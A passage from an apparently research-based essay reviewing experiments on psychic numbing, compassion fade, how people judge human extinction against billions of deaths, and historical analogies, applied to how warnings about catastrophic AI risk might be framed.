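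The average hides a difference between versions of the story. When the story gave no figure for American deaths, support was about 14 percent for either strike. When it predicted 40,000 American deaths, 50 percent supported the smaller strike and 36 percent the larger one. Some respondents were plainly weighing the deaths a strike would cause against the American deaths it would prevent. One wrote, "Killing 2 million people to protect 40,000 is not acceptable", then accepted 100,000 deaths for the same purpose. This person used the size of the toll to decide, which doesn't look much like psychic numbing.

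Another possible reason for the weak response to Iranian deaths, besides numbing, is that people can tell the two tolls apart but don't give enemy civilians much weight. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that public support for sparing civilians is "shallow and easily overcome by the pressures of war". The 2020 survey offers some support for this explanation, since people who thought Iran's leaders would be to blame for the deaths were far more likely to approve of the strike. People who are warned about AI are being asked to prevent deaths, not to inflict them on an enemy, and they and their families are among the possible victims. People may therefore be more sensitive to scale when the subject is AI than the nuclear experiments suggest.

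### Slow growth, a plateau or a fall

Writers on psychic numbing often confuse three claims: that concern grows slowly as deaths increase, that it stays flat, and that it falls. The first has the best support. It fits the ratings of war deaths, most of the studies Carson reviewed, and the small but real differences in preference between the two nuclear strikes.

Responses are sometimes flat, as with the birds and the approval of a nuclear strike, but a flat response is harder to interpret because the answer scale itself can produce it. People may feel differently about two death tolls and still give the same answer. Someone who strongly disapproves of killing 100,000 people has no stronger answer left for 2 million, and someone who rates her worry about a million deaths at 9 out of 10 cannot express a response 32 times as strong.

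The evidence that concern falls as the death toll rises is much weaker at this scale. People did not object noticeably less to 2 million deaths than to 100,000 in any of the nuclear experiments. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* rightly distinguishes a response that levels off from one that declines. But it treats the finding that people are less willing to help a fixed number of victims when more are in need as evidence of decline. That can happen while concern for the victims as a whole keeps growing, as the arithmetic for the two refugee camps shows. The better evidence for a real fall comes from donations to one or several victims, where the numbers are tiny by comparison.

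Advocates therefore have little reason to expect that saying "a billion" instead of "a million" will make people care either less or much more.

### When people see both numbers

Most of these results come from people judging each case on its own, and they can change a great deal when people compare cases side by side. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked 165 students how many lives a new treatment would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. About two-thirds required more lives saved when the disease was more common. Their typical answer was 9,000 for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000. The same students then ranked three treatments together, knowing how many deaths each would prevent. More than 60 percent ranked the treatments by lives saved, even though the one that saved the most lives cured the smallest share of patients. The second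 task also drew more attention to the number of lives saved, so the side-by-side comparison may not explain the whole difference.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* included a similar step. After their first answer, respondents learned of a revised plan and could choose between the ground war, a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and a strike that would kill 2 million. Among those who had first considered only the larger strike, support for it fell from 27.6 percent to 5.1 percent. In both groups, people who chose a strike picked the smaller one about seven times as often as the larger. Respondents had seemed almost indifferent to the twentyfold difference in deaths when each group considered only one strike, but it strongly affected their choices when they could compare the two.

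But in the group that had first seen only the larger strike, total support for a nuclear strike rose from 27.6 to 40 percent, and 169 people switched from the ground war to the smaller bomb. One called it "kind of like a bargain". Some of this rise is consistent, because a person can reject killing 2 million people to save American troops and accept killing 100,000. But that can't explain all of it, because the group that had first seen only the smaller strike ended up with the same three options, and its total support was 32.2 percent. The gap of about eight points seems to come from having considered the worse strike first.

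Comparing two death tolls can therefore help people tell them apart, but it can also make the smaller one seem acceptable. A speaker who first describes the death of all eight billion people and then an AI-designed epidemic that kills a million might leave an audience thinking of the epidemic as the good outcome. This is a guess based on a war scenario, but it is a reason to be careful about which number comes first.

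## One victim against many: the evidence on compassion fade

Compassion fade is the tendency to feel less sympathy or give less help as the number of victims rises. Much of the evidence for it comes from charity appeals in which the larger group is only two or eight children. Researchers often discuss it together with the identifiable victim effect, in which people are more willing to help one person who is described to them than people presented as a statistic. If both effects are real and apply to AI, an advocate would do better to describe one victim than to mention billions.

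### One child, two children and eight

In *The "identified victim" effect* (2005), Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tried to separate the effect of the number of victims from the effect of how much donors know about them. In one of their studies, a little over a hundred students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem read about either one sick child or eight who needed an expensive treatment to survive, and said how much they would give. The total cost was the same for one child as for eight, so a gift to the group should have looked like far better value. Half the students also saw names, ages and photographs. Students offered considerably more to a single child with these details than to a single child without them or to the group of eight. Without the details, they offered no more to one child than to eight. A further study with real money gave similar results.

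Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) found a much larger contrast in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 159 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each for a short survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version described Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger, and included her picture. Another gave statistics, such as that more than 11 million Ethiopians needed immediate food aid. People who read about Rokia gave an average of $2.38, while those who read the statistics gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story reduced donations by two-fifths.

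Teaching people about the effect did not help either. In a separate experiment by Small and colleagues with 121 people, those who first read a short lesson on it gave Rokia an average of $1.36, compared with $2.83 from those who did not. Gifts to the statistical victims hardly changed.

The Rokia experiment is the only one of the founding experiments in which the victims numbered in the millions, but it provides little evidence about the effect of numbers alone, because Rokia's letter also had a photograph, a story and a child's name. No participants read statistics about a few hundred hungry children, so the experiment can't show that people give less as the number of victims rises from hundreds to millions.

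*Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues, 2014) varied the number of children while keeping the presentation nearly constant. Swedish students read about Rokia, about a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or about both, always with names and pictures. When 208 students imagined giving up to 70 Swedish crowns, they offered an average of 37.7 to a single child and 26.3 in total to the pair. In a second experiment, 168 students could give away 70 crowns they had just earned, and the averages were closer, at 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for two. This smaller difference is significant at the usual 5 percent level only on a one-sided test, which ignores the possibility that people give more to two children. On the standard two-sided test, chance alone would produce a gap this large nearly one time in ten.

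### Weaker feelings

One explanation is that a single person arouses more feeling than a group, because people tend to form a detailed, coherent impression of an individual but only a vague one of a group. Västfjäll and colleagues tested this by recording activity in the cheek muscles used for smiling while 107 students looked at one, two or eight children. The muscles were most active for a single child and much less active for two. Donations also fell, from 24.9 crowns for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the muscles used for frowning, which psychologists associate with negative feelings, did not change reliably. In this experiment, then, a pleasant feeling faded, perhaps the warm glow of expecting to help, while distress stayed about the same.

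The researchers then tested whether people would give more to a group if it seemed like a single unit. Students were willing to give 31.8 crowns to one child and 20.0 to eight unrelated children shown in separate pictures. When the same eight appeared in one photograph as a family, students were willing to give 32.1. This result fits the explanation and suggests that fundraisers could raise more by presenting victims as a unit. But the donations were hypothetical, and the 131 students were split into five groups, an average of about 26 per group.

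The evidence from the letters about Rokia is less clear. In the experiment with 121 people, she received far more money than the statistical victims, but people's ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two letters. Feelings predicted donations most strongly among people who read about Rokia without the lesson, so perhaps her story led people to act on sympathy that the statistics also aroused.

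### A drop in the ocean

People may also give less to large groups because their help seems to make no difference. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*, considered four possible causes of the effect:

- Identified victims are more vivid.
- They are certain to die without help, while statistical deaths are only probable.
- Rescuers can save a high proportion of the people at risk.
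- The decision comes after the accident, when the victim is already known, and not before it.

"Explaining the Identifiable Victim Effect" (Jenni and Loewenstein, 1997) tested several features that might make people care more about identified victims. Participants rated the importance of saving the victims in scenarios with and without each feature, and the proportion saved mattered most. Jessica McClure, a toddler who fell into a well in Texas in 1987, was the only person at risk, so rescuing her saved everyone in danger. The public sent her family more than $700,000. But a gift that feeds one of three million hungry children seems to leave the problem unchanged.

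*Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* found the same preference for high proportions in refugee camps, although only part of that work has replicated. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* extended the idea to wood storks that had lost their nesting platforms in a hurricane. Volunteers would build 450 new platforms in both versions of the scenario, but the flock had 1,100 birds in one and 25,000 in the other. Students who did not consider themselves environmentalists were less willing to help the larger flock, while environmentalists were equally willing to help both. People who already care about a cause may be less influenced by how much of the problem remains.

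If doubt about making a difference causes the fade, reassurance should remove it. The psychologists Lim and DeSteno tested this with appeals, including one for victims of the civil war in Darfur, Sudan. According to the John Templeton Foundation's *The Paradox of Our Collapsing Compassion*, the fade disappeared once the researchers convinced participants that their actions would make a tangible difference.

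Some results don't fit this explanation. Västfjäll and colleagues found that students thought a gift was slightly more likely to make a real difference to one child than to two (4.4 against 4.1 on a five-point scale), but this belief did not account for the larger gifts to one child. In another experiment by Small and colleagues, people who had just solved arithmetic problems gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings. The problems were about moving objects and had no bearing on how much good $5 would do in Mali, so something besides a sense of futility must have reduced those gifts.

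### Holding emotion back

In *Escaping Affect* (2011), Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne proposed that large groups could arouse strong compassion, but that people prevent this feeling because they expect it to be costly or overwhelming. They showed 120 American students either one child from Darfur or eight. Half the students knew they would later be asked how much they would donate, while the other half were told only that they would rate their feelings.

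Students who did not expect to be asked about money felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Those who did expect it felt slightly more for the one child, but that difference could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that expecting the question lowered compassion for the eight children and removed their advantage. Cameron and Payne describe this less exactly, as compassion collapsing only when people expect a request for help.

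In their second experiment, sixty students moved a slider for a minute to show how upset they felt while looking at one, four or eight children. Among students who said they were good at managing their emotions, those who saw more children were less upset. Students who found it hard to manage their emotions did not show this pattern. In a third experiment, people showed compassion fade when the researchers told them to hold their feelings back, but not when they were told to let themselves feel.

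Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues (2022), in *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, repeated the first experiment with 1,177 people and the original materials. People felt more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not they had been told about a donation question. The researchers also found that the design did not reliably control whether people expected a donation request. About 59 percent of those told nothing about donating expected one anyway, presumably because pictures of suffering children look like a charity appeal, and a third of those told to expect one did not. Compassion was still higher for eight children when the researchers regrouped people by what they had expected.

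Slovic and Västfjäll, who helped write this replication, favour the rival view that groups arouse less feeling in the first place. The result counts against that view too, since eight children aroused more compassion than one. The replication did not repeat the second and third experiments, so the idea that people hold emotion back could still be right, but it has lost its best-known support.

### What happened when the samples grew

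*Helping one or helping many* (Butts et al., 2019), the main meta-analysis of compassion fade, pools 41 studies containing 95 separate samples and 13,259 people. People said they would help larger groups of victims less, and they also helped them less in practice. They expected less pleasure and less impact from helping a larger group, but their concern for the victims did not fall significantly. If that is right, "compassion fade" is a slightly misleading name, because people may feel just as sorry for eight children as for one but expect less from helping them.

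The samples in that meta-analysis averaged only about 140 people, which makes publication bias a concern. It was also published in 2019, before the large replications, which have mostly failed to find compassion fade.

The identifiable victim effect is small on average across experiments. Lee and Feeley pooled 41 results from 22 experiments in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an average correlation of 0.05 between describing a victim and receiving help, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That equals about 0.1 standard deviations, half of what is conventionally called a "small" effect. In the experiment with 121 people, individual gifts had a standard deviation of roughly $2, so an effect of this size would be worth about 20 cents, compared with the $1.66 gap between gifts for Rokia and gifts in response to the statistics. One of the largest studies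 in the pool, with 12,802 people, found a correlation of 0.004.

Lee and Feeley found that the effect is reliable mainly under particular conditions. It is more likely to appear when an appeal is for a single victim, when it shows a photograph of a child in poverty who bears little responsibility for the situation, and when it asks for money. These conditions would explain why experiments modelled on charity advertisements found the effect. They also make it a poor guide to messages about other kinds of danger.

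Maier, Wong and Feldman later reanalysed the same studies with a method that corrects for publication bias. They estimated the average correlation at 0.002, equivalent to a difference of less than one cent in the Rokia experiment. By their calculation, the data were about 15 times as likely if the effect did not exist as if it did. They also ran a preregistered replication of the Rokia experiment and found no evidence that people gave more to an identified victim. Their result is consistent with an effect of at most about 0.1 standard deviations. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only recorded replication of the original and marks it as failed.

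FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists one replication of the experiment comparing one child with eight, by Majumder and colleagues in 2024, and also marks it as failed. In a preregistered study, they analysed answers from 1,835 Americans, enough to detect an effect far smaller than the original. Participants gave no more money to a named and photographed child than to an anonymous one, and no more to one child than to eight. Their distress and sympathy did not differ either.

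The replication differed from the original study in ways that may have hidden an effect. Its participants imagined giving at most $5, while Kogut and Ritov had let students name any sum. The average gift was about $3 in every version, and many people chose the maximum, which left less room for differences to appear. The participants were also Americans recruited online instead of Israeli students, and the photographs were slightly distorted. But participants still offered less to children described as Russian than to children described as American, so the measure could detect some differences. If an effect depends on a particular scale, country and set of photographs, it is unlikely to be a general fact about compassion.

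It is therefore doubtful that concern falls as the number of victims grows, even at the small numbers where the evidence once looked strongest. But people gave the same amount to eight children as to one, which doesn't suggest that they respond well to scale. Majumder and colleagues point out that a larger group should arouse more concern, all else being equal, so their finding of no difference still needs explaining. It resembles the weak responses to scale found in research on psychic numbing.

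Side-by-side comparison may also help on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe, where visitors see many campaigns at once. Meier's *Compassion for all* found that campaigns there for larger groups of victims raised more money. But this could have other causes, since a campaign for a whole village may also start with more friends and relatives to share it. Meier controlled for the type of campaign and its description, but this can't rule out that explanation.

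### From strangers' hunger to one's own survival

Donors in these experiments are safe themselves and decide how much of $5 to give to a stranger who is already hungry or ill. Someone who hears that AI could kill a billion people is judging a possible future danger that would threaten her and her children, so she doesn't need compassion to want to prevent it.

Self-interest also gives her a reason to pay attention to the number. If an AI disaster killed people at random, her chance of dying would be 1 in 8,200 with a toll of a million and about 1 in 8 with a toll of a billion. Her own risk grows in proportion to the toll, even if her sympathy for strangers does not, so she should be more sensitive to scale than a donor is.

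*The Risks We Dread* is evidence against this argument. The disease threatened people's own community, yet the larger death toll did not frighten them more than the smaller one. Self-interest can make people sensitive to scale only if they convert a death toll into their own chance of dying, and many may not bother.

The explanation based on weak feelings should partly apply to AI catastrophe. Future victims of AI have no photographs, and in most accounts nobody knows who they will be. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, found that this uncertainty affects giving even when donors know nothing else about the victim. In their laboratory game, people who had kept their money could give some to others who had lost theirs, and they gave more when the recipient had already been chosen than when the choice was still to come. Potential donors to a housing charity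 also gave more when they read that a needy family "has been selected" than when it "will be selected". A warning that AI could kill a billion people leaves the victims unknown, but if the warning is that AI could kill everyone, every reader can identify at least one victim.

Uncertainty about whether anyone will die should weaken the response further. Jenni and Loewenstein describe a continuum from small risks spread over a whole population to certain death for every member of a group. A 1 percent chance of human extinction belongs near the small-risk end, even though it concerns everyone. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* belongs near the other end, if readers believe it and think someone will build superintelligence. Like the story of a child trapped in a well, it presents death as certain for everyone at risk, but it doesn't describe any individual victim. This suggests that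 the claimed probability could matter more than whether the predicted toll is one billion or eight billion.

The sense that one's help is too small to matter probably applies to AI risk too, but in a different form. A donor to famine relief sees how many hungry people her gift will not reach. A safety measure that prevented human extinction would save everyone, so there would be no unreached victims to discourage her. But most proposals would only reduce the risk. Cutting a 10 percent chance of extinction to 9 percent leaves nine-tenths of the danger, and one signature on a petition for that measure seems to contribute almost nothing. Lim and DeSteno's work suggests that advocates could counter this by showing people what their action would achieve, although it is easier to promise a tangible difference from a food parcel than from a law on AI.

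Holding back compassion to avoid the cost of helping should matter much less for warnings about AI. Signing a petition is free, and Cameron and Payne's account concerns feelings for people whose needs might overwhelm a helper. Someone may still dismiss a warning to protect herself from fear, but studies of sympathy for children in Darfur don't test that.

Västfjäll and colleagues tested a scenario closer to a catastrophe by asking 559 students to plan for a train leaking poisonous gas. One option would kill 40 or 60 people with equal probability. The other was an even gamble between 150 deaths and none, and about half the students chose it. When the gamble's better outcome was instead the death of one engineer, whom the researchers named and pictured, 34 percent chose it, although the expected toll rose only from 75 to 75.5. The figure was 33 percent with two named engineers and 40 percent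 with three, but that rise was not statistically significant.

Västfjäll and colleagues take this as evidence that people are especially reluctant to risk one identified life. But the engineer's death also removed any chance that nobody would die, and many students had said that this chance attracted them. No version of the gamble had a single unnamed victim, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of naming the victim from the effect of losing the chance of zero deaths. For an advocate choosing between one person's story and a count of billions, a direct test of single-victim stories about AI is better evidence than any of the charity research.

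## Whether people judge extinction differently from billions of deaths

Saying that an AI disaster could kill "everyone" can convey the loss of all later generations, which a death toll can't. If the disaster killed seven billion people, the survivors could still have children and rebuild. A listener who cares about later generations should find "everyone" far worse than "seven billion", but many people may think only of the additional deaths.

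### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked whether the bigger difference is between the first two or the last two. He believed that most people would say the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was "very much greater".

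Counting deaths supports the answer Parfit expected from most people. With 8.2 billion people alive, the smaller war would kill about 8.1 billion, and killing everyone would add only 82 million. Parfit replied that those last deaths would also end human history. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If a billion years were one day, 5,000 years of civilisation would last less than half a second.

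Parfit expected two groups with very different values to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by their total happiness, would object to losing all the happiness of future people. Others see little value in total happiness but care about science, art and progress toward a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries.

An opponent can answer that people who are never born lose nothing. On that view, everyone dying is worse than 99 percent dying mainly because 82 million more people die, and extinction is just the largest possible death toll. The public seems undecided. A later survey asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, and their average answer was 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

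### Zebras, sterility and a perfect future

That survey was part of the first test of Parfit's prediction, 35 years after he made it. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) studied about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States. They first checked whether people care about extinction at all. Of the 183 Americans, 78 percent called it bad, and the average rating of the need to prevent it was 6.0 out of 7.

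The researchers then adapted Parfit's outcomes. They replaced "peace" with "no catastrophe", because "peace" has pleasant associations, and did not say what kind of catastrophe they meant. They also lowered the smaller toll from 99 to 80 percent to make humanity's recovery more plausible. In the basic version, 257 British participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80 percent of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100 percent. The 213 who put them in that order, from best to worst, then said which difference was greater. Only 50 of them (23 percent) chose the difference between 80 and 100 percent. Schubert and colleagues say that these people found extinction "uniquely bad".

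The label can mislead, because the other 77 percent also ranked extinction as the worst outcome. They just thought the loss of the first 80 percent of humanity made the bigger difference.

Other participants read one of four variations. In one, the catastrophes killed zebras instead of people. In another, they left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to the basic version to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80 percent of its people and have a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. In the last, humanity would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or depression if it survived, even if it first had to recover from losing 80 percent of its people.

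The table shows the percentage of people who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The last column covers a small group who named reducing existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential) as their most important cause.

| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
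| Basic | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | not tested | not tested |
| Sterility | 47 | 29 | not tested | not tested |
| Long-term reminder | 50 | 39 | not tested | not tested |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues used the zebra and sterility versions to test whether sympathy for the dead explains the usual answer. They expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and less for people who cannot have children than for people who are killed. They predicted that with less immediate suffering to think about, more people would focus on the end of the species, and more did. But the American result for sterility could be due to chance, and the zebra result might instead be because conservation campaigns have taught people to think about wild animals as species.

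The reminder about the lost future gives clearer evidence because it did not change the number of deaths. In both countries, it roughly doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. That increase is hard to explain if people were only counting deaths, or if their answers followed Slovic's curve of diminishing feeling, though either could explain the basic result. On that curve, with an exponent of 0.5, killing 80 percent of humanity already produces 89 percent of the response to killing everyone. Apparently many people had not thought about the lost future until someone mentioned it.

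The reminder was also one-sided, since it gave people the main argument for finding extinction uniquely bad. Some may have taken it as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. No version asked people to think harder about the suffering of those who die. When someone suggested this after the talk published as *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) said his team had not considered it.

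Promising a perfect future had the largest effect, but that version told people both that humanity would recover from losing 80 percent of its people and that life would then be wonderful. Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and was not sure that a weaker version would persuade as many people. He suspected that pessimism makes people care less about losing the future, since people in an earlier study expected it to be slightly worse than the present. The 183 Americans in the published paper were a little more hopeful, rating the future at 4.5 on a scale where 4 meant about as good as today. Those who expected a better future tended to think extinction was worse, which fits his suspicion, but the correlation doesn't establish that hope was the cause.

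In a blog post also titled *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert concluded that Parfit was right about what most people would say, but that public views on extinction may be "relatively unstable". That seems fair, since a majority who change their answer after reading a few sentences probably did not have a settled view.

### "Billions would die" or "humanity would end"

Responses to the basic version suggest that, in a warning about AI, "humanity would end" may sound to many people like a somewhat larger version of "billions would die", and the writer may not notice this. In the existential-risk group, 24 of the 28 people who answered the question about the basic version found extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. To them, the word "extinction" already seems to include the lost future. Schubert and colleagues suggest that this judgment may be what motivates such people to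 work on the problem. Their involvement could also have led them to the judgment, because the researchers recruited them through a newsletter and online groups where Parfit's argument would have been familiar.

The gap between advocates and the public seems easy to narrow. Advocates could warn that nobody would be left to have children or rebuild, as the reminder did in more general terms. This would help understanding as well as persuasion, because many people overlook this consequence of extinction. Promising a future without war or sadness might persuade more people, but nobody knows that such a future is coming.

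The experiment is only a rough guide to this choice of words. Participants saw both catastrophes side by side, whereas someone who hears that AI could kill everyone usually has no near-extinction to compare it with. The smaller catastrophe also killed 80 percent of people, which would be about 6.6 billion today, whereas "a billion deaths", the figure Gates used, would leave seven people in eight alive. People might therefore find "everyone" much worse than "a billion" without thinking about future generations at all.

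### How likely extinction would have to be

Even someone who thinks extinction would be uniquely bad may not want governments to make preventing it their top priority, because she may think it is unlikely. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked people how likely they thought extinction was this century, and how likely it would have to be for prevention to become the very highest priority of governments and society.

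| Median answer | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of extinction this century | 5 percent | 15 percent |
| Chance needed to make it the top priority | 30 percent | 40 percent |

In the American sample, 71 percent of people set the threshold for top priority above their own estimate of the risk, as did 64 percent in the Chinese sample. The differences between the two countries could be due to chance. Other American groups gave lower median thresholds, of 20 and 22 percent, but these were still well above 5 percent.

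A threshold of 30 percent is very high. A 5 percent chance that all 8.2 billion people die amounts to 410 million expected deaths, more than the population of the United States. For someone who gives both median American answers, that is not enough to make preventing extinction the top priority, and expected deaths would have to reach about 2.5 billion. Coleman and colleagues say it is unclear why people set the threshold so high.

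People did not seem to think extinction was harmless or impossible to prevent. In each of the three surveys that asked, about two-thirds or more said it would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. In the first American survey, 92 percent thought humanity could do something to reduce the risk at least slightly. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. These are close to Parfit's reasons, and people recognised them when they saw them on a list, much as they responded to the reminder in the earlier experiment.

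For many people, then, the obstacle appears to be probability rather than scale. "Everyone" is already the largest possible toll, and restating it as "eight billion" gives no reason to think the event more likely. If people's stated thresholds are accurate, evidence that a catastrophe is likely should raise its priority more than describing the death toll more vividly.

### Fixed priorities, or priorities that depend on the question

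People's answers about how much priority extinction risk deserves depend heavily on how researchers ask, including whether they mention competing issues. In the first American survey, 63 percent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Since 71 percent of the same people said that extinction was not yet likely enough for that, at least a third must have contradicted themselves. When another 251 Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes.

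Coleman and colleagues also ran two experiments to see whether they could raise the priority people give to extinction. In the first, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. They said how likely this risk would have to be before it became society's highest priority, then answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in the world. The researchers hoped the contrast would make the scale of extinction clearer.

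It did lower the median threshold for extinction, from 20 to 9.5 percent. But this is still a weak response to scale. Suppose someone says that a threat to the city should come first if its probability is 50 percent, or 500,000 expected deaths. A threat to all 8.2 billion people would have the same expected deaths at a probability of about 0.006 percent.

The lower threshold also did not change people's priorities. Participants compared extinction prevention with healthcare, education and three other issues on a scale from −3 to +3, where positive numbers favoured extinction prevention. The average was 0.64 for those who had first considered the city and 0.54 for those who had not, a difference that chance could easily produce.

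In the second experiment, 568 Americans answered the questions, some of them after a 10- to 15-minute lesson on calculating expected value, with examples such as an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands. Most of those who took the lesson passed the practice questions, and the researchers then told them to use the method in their answers. The trained group's threshold and priorities were about the same as the untrained group's, but its median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent, compared with 12 percent. The lesson therefore raised the share of people who thought extinction was too unlikely to come first from 61 to 77 percent.

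These results weaken the claim that the perceived chance of extinction limits how much priority people give to preventing it. Priority did not rise when the threshold fell in the first experiment, or fall when the estimated chance fell in the second, as it should have if people decided by comparing the chance with a threshold. Coleman and colleagues think people's priorities may be relatively fixed, and perhaps people make up a threshold only when a researcher asks for one.

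But the two experiments also give some reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. People who received neither treatment averaged 0.54 in the first experiment, slightly in favour of extinction prevention, and −0.68 in the second, slightly in favour of the other issues. Both groups were Americans from the same online platform, surveyed about two months apart. People in the second experiment estimated the chance of extinction before they stated their priorities, while those in the first estimated it afterwards. Thinking about how unlikely extinction is may have lowered its priority. This is only a guess, because the two samples could differ in other ways, but it would be easy to test by randomly varying the order of the questions.

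The estimates of probability are uncertain. In a separate survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, American college graduates gave a median of 5 percent for extinction by 2100 when they answered in percentages. When people from the same sample later saw examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and filled in the blank in "a 1-in-X chance", their median was 1 in 15 million. A gap between 5 and 30 percent is therefore evidence that people think extinction is not likely enough, but weaker evidence of how much more likely they think it would have to be.

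### From extinction in general to AI

Neither team tested a warning about AI. Schubert and colleagues described an unspecified catastrophe, and Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction from any cause, sometimes listing AI as an example alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics. All but one of the surveys by Coleman and colleagues took place before the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Both teams also measured only opinions, not actions such as signing a petition, donating or writing to a representative, so their results don't show whether people who found extinction uniquely bad were more willing to act.

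Responses from the self-selected Harvard audience at Soares's AI talk only loosely support the idea that probability matters. Before the talk, their median risk estimate was already between 40 and 60 percent, above the usual threshold for top priority. But nearly everyone there endorsed a statement that described the risk only as "a" global priority, not the highest one.

If the thresholds reflect how people think, they create a problem for advocates who want to be both persuasive and accurate. In the survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, both the median estimate and the much higher mean fall below the usual threshold. An advocate who quotes either figure therefore gives most listeners a probability too low for them to make preventing extinction the top priority, by their own account.

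## Comparisons with nuclear war, genocide and other historical catastrophes

An advocate who worries that "5 percent" will sound too low can leave the number out and compare AI to nuclear weapons. A historical comparison refers to something that has already happened, unlike a forecast of extinction. But people who accept the comparison may also carry over ideas about who is to blame and what should be done, even if the speaker didn't intend that.

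### How conclusions come across with a comparison

In an analogy, psychologists call the familiar case the source and the new one the target. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, describe four steps in reasoning from one to the other. A person recalls a source, matches its parts to parts of the target, uses the match to draw conclusions about the target, and checks those conclusions against what she knows about the target.

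Someone who hears that AI is like the atomic bomb might match AI with the bomb, the AI companies with the Manhattan Project (the wartime American programme that built it), and worried computer scientists with worried physicists. She could then conclude that governments control AI, that secrecy can protect it, and that other countries are racing to catch up. Checking should correct the first conclusion, because private companies build most advanced AI. But she can only check it if she already knows something about AI, and people who know little probably rely on the comparison most.

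Familiar comparisons sometimes mislead people about disease. Likening smallpox to chickenpox can help people understand how smallpox spreads, but it can also suggest that smallpox mostly affects children. *Comparing the Antimicrobial Resistance Crisis to the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which is about microbes that no longer respond to drugs, describes how a comparison could lead people to underestimate the threat or connect it with the wrong treatments.

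Irrelevant details can also lead people to recall an unsuitable event. The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested this in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981) by asking 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis, described with irrelevant reminders of past wars. In one version, refugees fled in boxcars and officials met in Winston Churchill Hall, which recalled the Second World War. In another, refugees fled in small boats and officials met in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during much of the Vietnam War. Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response.

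Gilovich found something similar in football. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college coaches rated imaginary players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. All three samples were very small, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the comparison influenced even experienced coaches.

Spellman and Holyoak think that superficial similarities matter mainly when people recall a past event. Once people have one in mind, they are fairly good at comparing causes and ignoring irrelevant details. Gilovich's result may therefore apply less to AI warnings, because the speaker supplies the past event and the listener only has to decide how well it fits.

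### Saddam Hussein as Hitler

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Americans argued about whether to go to war. Supporters of war called Saddam Hussein a new Hitler who would grow more dangerous unless someone stopped him early, while opponents warned of another Vietnam. The two comparisons implied opposite responses to the same crisis. Spellman and Holyoak thought it hardly an exaggeration to say that "the United States went to war over an analogy".

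Their experiments tested only how people fill in the rest of a comparison. In the first two days of the war, they asked students in Los Angeles to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and name the best match for President George Bush, the United States, Kuwait and others. Of the 122 who attempted this, only 42 gave answers complete and clear enough for the main analysis, and 39 named no counterpart for Bush. Spellman and Holyoak took the gaps as a sign that students knew little about the Second World War, though some students may have thought Bush had no counterpart. A comparison with a past event can't explain much to people who don't know the event.

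Of the 42 people, 21 matched Bush with Franklin Roosevelt and the United States with itself during World War II, while 13 matched Bush with Winston Churchill and the United States with Britain. Only eight paired a leader with the other leader's country. The two analogies are quite different, because Britain declared war when Hitler invaded Poland, whereas the United States joined more than two years later, after Japan bombed it. People who agreed that Saddam was Hitler could still disagree about their own country's role.

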